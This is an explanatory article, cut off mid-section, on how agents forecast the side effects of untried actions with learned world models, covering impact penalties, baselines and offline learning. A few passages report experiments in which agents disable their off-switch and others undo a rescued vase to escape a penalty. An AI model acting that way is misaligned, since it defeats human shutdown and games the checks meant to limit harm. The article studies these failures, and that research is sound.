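# Forecasting the side effects of untried actions with a learned world model

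## The problem of foreseeing harm from an action nobody has tried

In artificial intelligence research, a side effect is a change that an agent causes but its task did not require. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot or a driverless car. Many side effects are harmless, but some do irreversible damage, and to avoid those an agent has to judge what an action will change before taking it. Past results are a fair guide to an action the agent has taken often, but it needs a forecast for one it has never taken. The forecast usually comes from a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what follows from a given situation and action. Because that model learned from other actions, its predictions can be least accurate for untried actions, where the agent depends on them.

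*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but the room also contains electrical sockets and walls, and listing every possible disruption in advance may not be feasible.

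Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define a side effect as any change in the real world that carrying out a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The change counts even if the model doesn't include it. In one case they list, a side effect is impossible under the learned model's dynamics. Forbidding the side effect then gives little protection, because a plan that avoids it in the model can still cause it in the real world.

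### Why the agent cannot simply try it

In an invented example, a warehouse robot has to carry a bin to the packing station. It can wait, take a long route that it has driven 400 times and has records of every drive for, or take a shortcut that it has never driven, which passes a rack that might fall.

A learning system normally finds out what an action does by taking it. Exploration means choosing actions that look less than ideal on current information because the agent can learn from them. In a video game, the worst outcome is a lost life, but with the rack, trying the harmful action causes the accident. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the alternative with someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. They also note that engineers often hard-code the avoidance of known disasters, for instance with a helicopter routine that gains altitude whenever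 the ground is too close. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the dilemma to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way to tell beforehand which is which. Avoiding an untried action may mean missing the high reward, but trying it may leave the agent with low reward permanently, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without further assumptions.

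They argue that nearly all of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error. The assumption may be explicit, as when the experimenter periodically resets the environment, or implicit in how the agent is scored. If the theorist compares the agent only with the best it could do from its present position, an agent that has fallen into Hell gets a perfect score, because every action there is equally bad.

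Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, worked out what happens without the assumption. They consider agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If the true environment also offers no way to collect near-maximal reward forever, then any given event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to bring it about. The event could be the agent's destruction or the rack falling. The theorem concerns the infinite long run and agents with a far stronger guarantee than any working robot has, so it can't be used to predict what will happen in the warehouse next week. But it does suggest that the danger lies in thorough exploration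 itself, and that cleverer exploration algorithms will not remove it.

### States, actions and imagined futures

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, supplies the vocabulary for the rest of the problem. The definitions here follow Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment: where the robot is, what it carries, how the rack stands. An *action* $a$ is something the agent can do there. The environment's dynamics, $T(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability of each possible next state $s'$. The *reward* $r(s, a)$ is a number for how well that step served the task, and a *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for a policy that maximizes

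$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

the expected total reward over a horizon of $H$ steps. The *value* of a state is the same kind of sum, counted from that state onward.

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a consequence 50 steps away carries about 8% of its full weight, so even a perfect forecast of a delayed, harmful side effect may barely affect the agent's choice.

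The agent does not have $T$, so it learns a substitute. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning researchers often define a world model narrowly, as a learned transition function $\hat{T}$ plus a learned reward predictor $\hat{R}$, while others use the term for general-purpose simulators. With either kind, the agent can produce a *rollout* by feeding the current state and a candidate action into the model, then feeding the predicted next state back in with another action, and so on. A robot can simulate driving the shortcut a thousand times this way without moving. But any mistake in the first predicted state becomes part of the input for the second, and the survey lists such compounding errors among the field's persistent challenges.

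This procedure still produces predictions where it has no data. A neural network returns an output for any input of the right format, and the output for the shortcut has the same form as the output for the long route. Amodei and colleagues cite speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings, which do very badly on noisy speech and often assign high confidence to their errors.

### The nearest tested case: learning from a fixed record

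An agent in offline reinforcement learning is in almost the same position as the robot. The algorithm receives a fixed set of recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the next state and the reward, and must learn the best policy it can from them. It collects no more data, and the policy acts in the real environment only after training ends. Levine and colleagues mention medicine as a natural use, because hospitals hold years of treatment histories and letting a half-trained policy experiment on patients would be unacceptable.

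Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions, can be seen as a problem of answering "what if" questions. To improve on the record, a policy has to do something the record does not contain, but standard machine learning methods assume that new cases will resemble the training cases. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an over-optimistic prediction tends to get corrected because the agent tries the action, gets a poor result and revises its estimate. An offline agent cannot try the action, so the error remains. Searching for the policy with the best predicted results can even favor such errors, a problem known as model exploitation.

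One result they report shows how much worse a learner can do without feedback. Suppose a learner is given the correct action for every recorded state but still errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on states like those in the record. Over $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes is $C + H^2\epsilon$, where $C$ is a constant. If the learner can also follow its own policy, collect the states it reaches, and get correct actions for those, the bound falls to $C + H\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the second term is 100 in the offline case, which would allow a mistake at every step, and 1 in the other. The gap arises because one mistake can carry the offline learner into states unlike any in its record, where the 1% no longer applies and more mistakes follow. These are worst-case bounds on imitating correct actions, not on predicting side effects, but a world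 model's rollout can drift away from its training data in the same way. The remedy is to visit the unfamiliar states and find out what is right there, which the robot should not do with the rack.

The analogy is limited because offline methods aim to maximize reward, and a fallen rack may not affect the reward at all. Researchers can also test the finished policy in a simulator, where failures do no damage, and these tests provide the evidence about which methods work. Levine and colleagues also note that if the data contain no examples of some high-reward region, it may be impossible to discover that region. Since they think nothing can be done about this, they assume the data are adequate, but someone who wants to know about the shortcut can't assume that.

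### Chance and ignorance

A forecast can be uncertain because of chance in the world (*aleatoric* uncertainty) or because of a lack of knowledge (*epistemic* uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

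After 400 drives on the long route, the remaining uncertainty is mostly chance, such as whether somebody steps into the aisle this time, whereas the uncertainty about the shortcut is mostly ignorance. Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on what one measures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature to the data can make seemingly random outcomes predictable. Similarly, checking a rack's bolts may show that its fall was predictable rather than bad luck.

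Epistemic uncertainty is usually distinguished from aleatoric uncertainty by whether more data reduces it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this depends on which data are added. The proof uses two situations, $X=0$ and $X=1$, and a hidden fair coin $J$. All the training data come from $X=0$, where outcomes are random and unrelated to $J$. At $X=1$, the outcome equals $J$. Uncertainty about the outcome at $X=1$ stays at exactly one bit however many examples come from $X=0$, but a single observation at $X=1$ removes all of it. In a noisy version where a share $\eta$ of the data comes from $X=1$, a sample of size $n$ still removes almost none of the uncertainty unless $\eta$ is at least about $1/n$.

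Young built the example so that the recorded data carry no relevant information at all. If $X=0$ is the long route and $X=1$ is the shortcut, another 400 drives on the long route would therefore teach the robot nothing about the shortcut. Real robots are better off, because 400 drives do teach a robot about its own braking and turning, and some of that carries over to another aisle. It is much less clear whether those drives teach it anything about the rack. Finding out what would happen there requires driving past the rack, unless the information can come some other way, such as from an inspection.

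### Missed harms and invented harms

A forecast can miss a real harm or predict one that won't happen. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021) describe real cases that resemble both errors in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. In Florida, a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. In Boston, driverless cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and would not move. The cars' software lacked the information that edging forward would scare the birds away, and the developers later added it.

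A serious missed harm can be worse than a false alarm because it may be impossible to repair. The developers could take their time fixing the seagull problem, but a self-driving car, as Plaut and colleagues point out, cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. This difference can justify many false alarms. If a fallen rack is a thousand times as bad as one detour, a forecaster that turns the robot away from the shortcut a thousand times breaks even if just one of those detours prevents a fall.

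Invented harms tend to go uncorrected. A robot discovers a harm it missed when the rack comes down. If it wrongly expects the rack to fall, however, it never drives past, so it never collects the evidence that it was wrong and keeps taking the detour for as long as the warehouse runs.

### A guarantee before the first action

If the first trial of an action may be disastrous, a safety method has to work fully before that trial. Schimpf and Fluri (2022), in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, explicitly require a method to provide guarantees about its safety before it first acts in the real world. They argue that any system people mean to use will eventually face the real world for the first time, and that no development environment can guarantee the system is prepared, because every such environment leaves out part of reality. They add that even simple tasks can have terrible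 side effects, as when a robot fetching coffee tramples a small child in its way.

Schimpf and Fluri then examine three leading methods, relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and future tasks, and find that none meets the demand. All three rely on an impact measure, a number for how much an action changes the world compared with some default course of events. To compute that number, each method first needs a warm-up period to learn estimates of what the agent could still reach or achieve. Estimates learned in a development environment may not carry over to the real one, but if the warm-up happens in the real world, the agent is unprotected until it is over. Schimpf and Fluri offer arguments rather than experiments, and they are writing about a future artificial general intelligence, but a warehouse robot with a new aisle has the same problem on a smaller scale.

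Their second premise makes the demand harder to satisfy. If no amount of preparation can be known to suffice, the guarantee can't depend on the agent having already learned the right thing. Heaven or Hell also rules out an unconditional promise of good results. Any guarantee must therefore be conditional, and Schimpf and Fluri do ask that a method state the settings in which it works and the side effects it prevents. The conditions Plaut and colleagues find in earlier work are that errors are recoverable, that the agent has enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe, or that it can ask someone for help.

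A robot with none of these could still avoid the rack by refusing every unfamiliar route. Schimpf and Fluri also reject the general version of this approach, which is to block all high-impact actions. They argue that some of these actions will be necessary, and that the methods they examined cannot tell the good ones from the bad.

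## Choosing an impact measure and what it requires of the model

To do better than refusing every unfamiliar route, the warehouse robot has to weigh what a route gains against what it disturbs. An impact measure supplies the number for the disturbance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such measures into two parts that a designer can choose separately. One is a baseline state $s'_t$, which stands for how things would or should have been. The other is a deviation measure $d(s_t; s'_t)$, which gives the distance of the actual state from the baseline. At each step the agent receives

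$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty weight, whose choice is a problem of its own.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban on all irreversible actions. For example, a robot can walk around a vase if it takes a little more time, so a moderate penalty is enough to save the vase. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but the reward for the task outweighs the penalty, so the robot can still make it. A ban would prevent it from doing so.

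### What to compare with

The easiest baseline is the starting state, because the agent only has to remember it, but the world also changes without the agent's help. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. With two of the three deviation measures they tried, an agent penalized for deviating from the starting state took the dish off the belt, which they call interference. It did so because eating the dish is irreversible and the penalty did not distinguish the diner's changes from the agent's.

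The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would break if left on a moving belt. The vase is broken in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can collect its reward and then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, as agents with several versions of this penalty did in the experiments.

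*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. This *stepwise inaction* baseline penalizes each effect once, when the agent earns its reward, so the agent no longer gains by undoing the rescue. Delayed harm is harder to handle. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The remedy is to run both branches forward with the agent doing nothing and compare them later.

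Their off-switch example shows how much this matters. An agent will be shut down in two steps unless it disables the switch. If it compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, the difference is small, because it could still disable the switch after waiting. With their default discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 250.

Even with lookahead, the stepwise penalty fails in some cases. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that leaves a house to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the default outcome already includes the broken vase, so walking away adds no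 penalty. The paper therefore recommends running the inaction baseline from the beginning of the episode, although the 2018 paper had favored the stepwise version.

"Doing nothing" may not be harmless either. A car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, so spilling coffee in it would carry no penalty when compared with the crash. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a related reference value proposed by Kosoy, which is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. This is a standard for performance, but delegating to a human could also serve as a baseline for impact where doing nothing is dangerous. The agent would then have to forecast what the human would do.

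### Measuring the deviation

One simple deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability $R(x; y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ as a number that is 1 if the agent is already in $y$, shrinks with each step needed to get there, and is 0 if getting there is impossible. The measure is then $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$. Its flaw is that every irreversible action gets the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. In one test, the agent has to push a box out of its way, either to the right or down into a corner where it will be stuck. Strictly speaking, both moves are irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Both therefore get the same penalty, and the agent takes the shorter path, which puts the box in the corner.

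*Relative reachability* fixes this by considering every state the agent might want to reach later:

$$\text{Loss}(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x)\big).$$

This is the average loss of reachability over all $N$ possible states $x$. Pushing the box into the corner puts many more states out of reach than pushing it to the right, so it gets a larger penalty.

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces states with tasks. It uses Q-values: $Q_i(s, a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could collect on task $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then acted as well as possible. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary tasks, which the agent never has to carry out, and the penalty is

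$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i} \big| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \big|,$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Turner and colleagues divide this sum by $\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)$, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter, before multiplying it by the penalty weight. Surprisingly, the auxiliary tasks need not resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to keep an agent from wedging a crate into a corner. Their explanation is that breaking something useful spoils a wide range of goals at once, probably including the one the designer forgot to mention.

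Relative reachability penalizes only losses, whereas AUP also penalizes gains. Penalizing gains matters when an agent can disable its off-switch. An agent that avoids shutdown loses no abilities compared with being shut down, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it from disabling the switch. In the 2019 tests, both agents with a losses-only penalty did so. However, penalizing gains may also make an agent hold back from changes people would welcome.

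### Three forecasts behind one number

Whichever impact measure the robot uses, it needs to predict what taking the shortcut will do, what will happen if it doesn't take it, and what it could still achieve in each case. The two values in the AUP formula, $Q_i(s, a)$ for acting and $Q_i(s, \varnothing)$ for waiting, each combine the immediate effect with everything achievable afterward. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, is organized around how errors in a learned world model lead to unsafe decisions. For an impact penalty, one can trace this term by term.

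In this example, the only auxiliary task is fetching goods from the rack, which is worth 10 while the rack stands and 0 once it has fallen. The shortcut would actually bring the rack down, but waiting would not.

| Error in the model | What it corrupts | Resulting penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $\lvert 0 - 10 \rvert = 10$ |
| The rack survives the shortcut | The effect of the action | $\lvert 10 - 10 \rvert = 0$ |
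| The rack falls even if the robot waits | The course of events without the action | $\lvert 0 - 0 \rvert = 0$ |
| The robot could easily put the rack back up | What the robot could still achieve | $\lvert 9 - 10 \rvert = 1$ |
| Every value is 3 too high | Both Q-values equally | $\lvert 3 - 13 \rvert = 10$ |

The opposite error is predicting harm that would not occur. If the shortcut is safe but the model predicts a fall, the penalty is 10 when it should be 0.

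The last row of the table shows that an error common to both Q-values cancels out. Unfortunately, the errors for the shortcut and for waiting are unlikely to match, because the robot has waited many times and has never driven the shortcut. Turner and colleagues use a bound that makes the point precisely. The error in the penalty is at most

$$\sum_i \Big( \big|\text{error in } Q_i(s, a)\big| + \big|\text{error in } Q_i(s, \varnothing)\big| \Big).$$

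They use it to prove that a penalty learned by trial and error converges to the correct one. The proof assumes unlimited exploration, meaning that the agent keeps trying every action. If the agent never tries an action, there is no reason for the first error to shrink for that action.

The choice of baseline determines how much the model has to predict about the world without the action. A starting-state baseline requires no prediction of this kind. Stepwise inaction requires predicting one step, plus the rollouts for delayed effects. Inaction from the beginning requires predicting an entire history in which the robot never moved, so small errors can build up. The robot also can't check that history afterward, even for familiar actions, because it only observes what happened when it moved.

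Even with a perfect model, AUP can miss side effects because it takes the absolute difference between Q-values, which are already averages over chance outcomes. An action that is equally likely to raise or lower an auxiliary value by 10 therefore gets no penalty on that task. Relative reachability, as Krakovna and colleagues define it, compares states one at a time, so gains in one outcome can't offset losses in another.

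The agent may also be unable to observe the whole state. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts AUP to that case by measuring how much the expected auxiliary utilities differ between two beliefs about the state. One example of an auxiliary utility is whether the off-switch still works. If the agent breaks the switch but its belief doesn't reflect the damage, this version of the penalty is zero as well.

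### Where the experiments got their numbers

In the published tests, the agents mostly did not have to forecast any of this from limited data. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 agents learned reachability from transitions they had experienced, over 9,000 episodes with gradually decreasing exploration, and a perfect simulator supplied the results of doing nothing. Turner and colleagues' 2019 agent spent 6,000 episodes learning its auxiliary Q-values, acting at random for the first 4,000. The versions that planned ahead used those values with a perfect model of the next nine steps.

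With a perfect model, AUP achieved the best possible outcome in all five small test worlds, while an ordinary agent failed in three. A version of AUP without the perfect model failed the off-switch test, where the penalty depended most on a forecast, because it could not look ahead to the delayed shutdown.

The agents that Krakovna and colleagues trained in 2020 came closer to learning everything. Their method rewards an agent for remaining able to reach randomly chosen goal states later, and the agent learned its baseline from its own experience of waiting. Where it had never waited, it assumed that nothing would change. An agent that had not yet waited in the starting state therefore used that state as its baseline, which risks interference. After 50,000 to 1 million training episodes in these simple worlds, the shortcut made little difference to the results.

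The same paper suggests that errors in estimating what could still be achieved can lead to side effects. When the agent computed those values exactly, it caused no side effects in the vase test, the box test or a puzzle with two boxes. When a neural network approximated them, the agent averaged 0.12, 0.22 and 0.53 side effects per episode, respectively. On a puzzle with three boxes, which was too large for the exact method, the approximate agent averaged 1.04, compared with 3 for an agent with no penalty. The exact and approximate versions also differed in discount factor and, on the puzzles, in training time, so the approximation may not explain the whole gap between them.

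*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports the largest of these experiments. It used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to the number of living neighbors. An agent moves through the grid, creating or destroying cells for reward. The grid also contains green patterns that don't affect the reward, and the agent can wreck them just by walking too close. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the level had evolved without the agent's interference. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 points.

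The researchers trained agents on four tasks, generally with four sets of eight random levels per task and five runs per set. They compared AUP with the same training algorithm without a penalty, and with a simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | AUP's reward, against the unpenalized agent's | The simpler starting-state penalty |
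|---|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build gray cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build gray cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |

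The right-hand column supports the argument about baselines. A penalty for differences from the starting state works well as long as only the agent causes change. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered about and rarely accomplished anything.

AUP's results required the agent to try out many actions. It first took 100,000 random steps to collect images, which the researchers used to train a network that compresses each image into a single number, the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent another million steps learning Q-values for that reward. During these 1.1 million steps, it received no penalty for destroying green patterns. The penalty applied only for the remaining 3.9 million steps of a typical run. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the method can still allow serious mistakes during training, because it only restrains what the agent eventually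 learns to do.

These results are not evidence about untried actions, because the researchers tested the agents on the levels they had trained in, using moves the agents had made many times. The penalty relied on Q-values learned from experience, not on a world model's forecasts. A robot trained this way would have to knock over many racks before its penalty for the shortcut became informative. In a separate test with a new level in every episode, the AUP agent still caused fewer side effects than the unpenalized agent. The penalty can therefore carry over to new arrangements of cells, though the moves and the rules of the game stayed the same in that test.

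In the experiment, more complicated auxiliary rewards were harder to learn and, for most settings, were associated with more side effects. Turner and colleagues suspect that the cause was less accurate Q-value estimates.

### Effects the model cannot represent

A model's state includes only some features of the environment. If it leaves out the rack, the state is the same whether the rack is standing or fallen. Every Q-value computed from that state is then also the same, so the penalty for knocking the rack over is zero. Adding more auxiliary tasks doesn't help, because their rewards can't depend on the rack either. The penalty may still capture some of the damage indirectly, because a fallen rack also blocks the aisle, which the robot's map probably includes.

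Klassen and colleagues discuss this problem for symbolic planning, where a model describes the world through a vocabulary of facts that can be true or false. People who write such a model by hand for one goal tend to include only what matters for that goal. A learned model can make the problem worse, because the person setting the goal may not know what the vocabulary contains and may never have thought carefully about the situation. Learned models could also help, because future general-purpose ones may have vocabularies large enough to express "the vase is broken" even when nobody asked about vases. A planner could then try to change as few facts as possible.

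Klassen and colleagues support the hopeful half with a planning problem in which a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. A planner that counts which goals become unreachable for the animals can do better by cleaning up a few patches. However, the researchers wrote the oil and its effects into the model by hand, so the example shows that a planner can avoid an effect its model includes, but not whether a model learned from data would include it. They recognize this gap and call for methods that learn more of an action's effects than the current goal requires. In the meantime, they discuss offering a person several different plans to choose from. Someone who knows the rack is loose can reject the shortcut even if the model cannot represent racks, but people may not have time to review every plan.

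A world model learned from raw images may also represent too little of the scene. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) used a model that compresses each camera image into an embedding of 192 numbers and predicts the next embedding. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to carry a cube across a table with a hole in it. The arm took up most of the image, and the embedding barely changed when the cube moved. The planner dropped the cube and matched the arm's pose in the goal image. The paper's method succeeded in 0.5% of episodes. Planning with a single prediction failed every time, even with the hazard switched off, so the hole was not the main problem. Policies trained directly on the same embeddings succeeded 25% to 32.5% of the time, so the embeddings evidently contained some information about the cube, but the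 signal was too weak for the planner to use.

### Outcomes that disappear in an average

A model can also represent the rack accurately and still fail to predict its fall. Many world models learn by minimizing squared error, and the single prediction that does this is the average of the possible outcomes. If an agent crossing thin ice sometimes gets across and sometimes falls through, such a model predicts an average of the two outcomes, which never happens.

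Chowdhury and colleagues call this the mean trap. In their example, the direct route over the ice takes 10 steps and a detour takes 20. On the direct route, the agent falls through half the time and is then stuck until the episode ends at step 50. The direct route therefore takes $0.5 \cdot 10 + 0.5 \cdot 50 = 30$ steps on average, so the detour is better.

They prove that no planner can reliably find this out from the average alone. In a second hypothetical world, stepping onto the ice always leads to the in-between state, and the goal is reachable from there in the usual time. The average prediction is the same in both worlds, so the planner behaves the same way on its first step. Taking the detour wastes 10 steps in the second world, and crossing wastes 10 on average in the first. More generally, with a fall probability $p$, a direct route of $T$ steps and an episode of $L$ steps, the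 planner's expected losses in the two worlds add up to at least $\lfloor p(L - T)/2 \rfloor$. Searching more or replanning often does not help, because the model's prediction no longer contains the information needed to tell the worlds apart.

CoLaP, a planning method, leaves the world model unchanged and adds a small network that draws eight possible futures for each plan. A second network estimates how long the agent would need to reach the goal from each one, and the plan can branch depending on what the agent observes. The tests covered nine simulated tasks, seven of which had an irreversible hazard that a typical crossing triggered half the time. CoLaP succeeded in 66.8% of episodes on average, compared with 45.4% for the world model's original planner. It did worse than other methods on the three tasks that involved moving objects, where planning was already poor without the hazard.

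Four tasks on which planning works almost perfectly without the hazard give a cleaner comparison:

| Version of the planner | Average success on the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Full CoLaP | 91.4% |
| Without branching | 88.9% |
| One predicted future instead of eight | 70.1% |
| Distance to the goal instead of time needed | 63.4% |
| None of the three additions | 55.4% |

The planner needed to see that it might fall, and also to estimate what it could still achieve afterward. An agent that has fallen through the ice may be lying close to the goal, so a score based on distance would count the fall as progress. Relative reachability and AUP depend on the same forecast of what is still achievable. The researchers also gave the single-prediction planner at least 20 times as many candidate plans. On a slightly different set of four tasks, this raised its success rate from 59.6% to 61.8%, while CoLaP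 reached 81.4%.

They then checked whether the fall was visible in the predictions. Using recorded moments near a hazard, they trained a simple classifier to tell from an embedding whether the agent had fallen. A single prediction can't show both outcomes, and when the agent really did fall, the classifier labeled the prediction "not fallen". When they sampled 64 futures for each moment near the ice, both outcomes appeared for 31% of those moments.

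An impact penalty can depend on whether outcomes are averaged before or after they are valued. Suppose a standing rack is worth 10, a fallen one is worth 0, and the rack falls on one trip in ten. Averaging the values, as correctly learned Q-values do, gives $0.9 \cdot 10 + 0.1 \cdot 0 = 9$ and a penalty of 1. Averaging the outcomes first might produce a picture of a very slightly tilted rack, and if the model values that as a standing rack, the penalty is 0. This can happen even when the robot has plenty of data and has seen the rack fall.

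The sampled futures can be relied on to include a fall only if the training data contain falls. In the training data for these tasks, the simulated arm broke in 21.6% of the recorded episodes for one task and 15.5% for another. Without retraining, CoLaP still succeeded in 93.5% of episodes when the researchers raised the chance of falling through the ice from 50% to 75%, but this change only made a known accident more frequent. The robot has no recorded falls on the shortcut, so a sampler trained on such data would not learn to generate one. The estimate of remaining time can make the opposite error and treat a safe state as a trap. It identifies traps as states that no recorded episode ever leaves, and the supporting proof assumes that the data contain every transition that can occur. If the data are sparse, a safe aisle that nobody has driven out of would also be classed as a trap.

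## Judging whether the data can support a forecast

A world model returns a forecast for the shortcut whether or not the records contain anything relevant to it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the observed frequencies determine the best-fitting model only for combinations of state and action that appear in the data. That model is undefined for every other combination, which leaves a set of plausible models that make the same predictions for the recorded combinations but can differ on the rest. For example, a model in which the rack always falls when the robot drives past and a model in which it never falls fit the 400 drives on the long route equally well.

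Ni and colleagues show this with two slot machines. Their data came only from the first machine, which pays out half the time. They trained several networks on these data to estimate each machine's average payout. The estimates for the first machine agreed closely, but the spread for the second was about ten times as large. With no data on the second machine, each estimate depended on how that network happened to extrapolate.

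A forecast for an untried action therefore rests on assumptions that connect that action to other actions. Some of these assumptions are very good, and people rely on them every day. But each covers only certain effects and can fail at a threshold, such as the point where a leaning rack tips over.

### How far counting goes

The most cautious approach makes no such connections and treats every combination of state and action as a separate experiment. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an error bound of this kind for a world with a finite number of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$. If the agent has tried an action $n$ times in a given state, the model's error there is at most

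$$u = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8n} \ln \frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}}.$$

This holds for all states and actions at once with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The error is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the model's probability for any event and the true probability, so it cannot exceed 1.

For a warehouse with 100 states, 4 actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$ and the bound is about $\sqrt{130/n}$.

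| Trials of the action in that state | Bound on the model's error | Highest fall probability still plausible if the rack never fell |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.03% |
| 400 | 0.57 | 0.75% |
| 130 | Just under 1 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 11.4, which exceeds the maximum of 1 | 95% |
| 0 | No bound | 100% |

After 400 trials, the bound allows a model's predicted probability to be wrong by 57 percentage points, so an event given a 1% chance could have a true chance as high as 58%. Below about 130 trials, the bound doesn't rule out any probability. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it is too conservative for practical use, and that a planner required to respect it may find no acceptable plan. They replace it with an adjustable penalty that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

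The right-hand column comes from a simpler calculation about one yes-or-no question, whether the rack falls on a trip. If it falls with probability $p$ on each trip, the chance of $n$ safe trips in a row is $(1-p)^n$, and the column gives the $p$ at which that chance is 5%. The numbers are much smaller because the calculation covers one event, chosen in advance, instead of the probabilities of all 100 next states for all 400 combinations of state and action. Someone who knows which side effect matters can therefore learn a lot more from the same records. The calculation assumes that the trips are independent and that conditions stay the same.

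A more detailed description of the world makes the counts smaller. Suppose the designer adds one fact to the state, whether the rack is loaded, and half the drives fall into each group. The model now has 200 states with 200 trials each, and the bound rises from 0.57 to 1.18, which is too high to be useful. If the state includes exact positions or camera images, practically every situation is new and almost every count is zero or one. But the model still has to represent the rack in enough detail to express the harm, so the designer has to justify treating situations that differ in those details as alike.

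Neither calculation helps with the shortcut, where $n$ is zero. Even one safe trip would only exclude fall probabilities above 95%.

### Similar actions, similar effects

The most common way to go beyond the counts is to assume smoothness, meaning that a small change in the action produces only a small change in the result. In mathematical form, there is a constant $L$ such that

$$|f(x) - f(x_0)| \le L \cdot |x - x_0|,$$

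where $x_0$ is an action with records, $x$ is the untried action, and $f$ is the effect. This allows a forecast with an error margin that grows with the distance from the nearest record. If the robot has braked from 1.0 and 1.2 meters per second, smoothness justifies a forecast for 1.1, and a more tentative one for 1.3.

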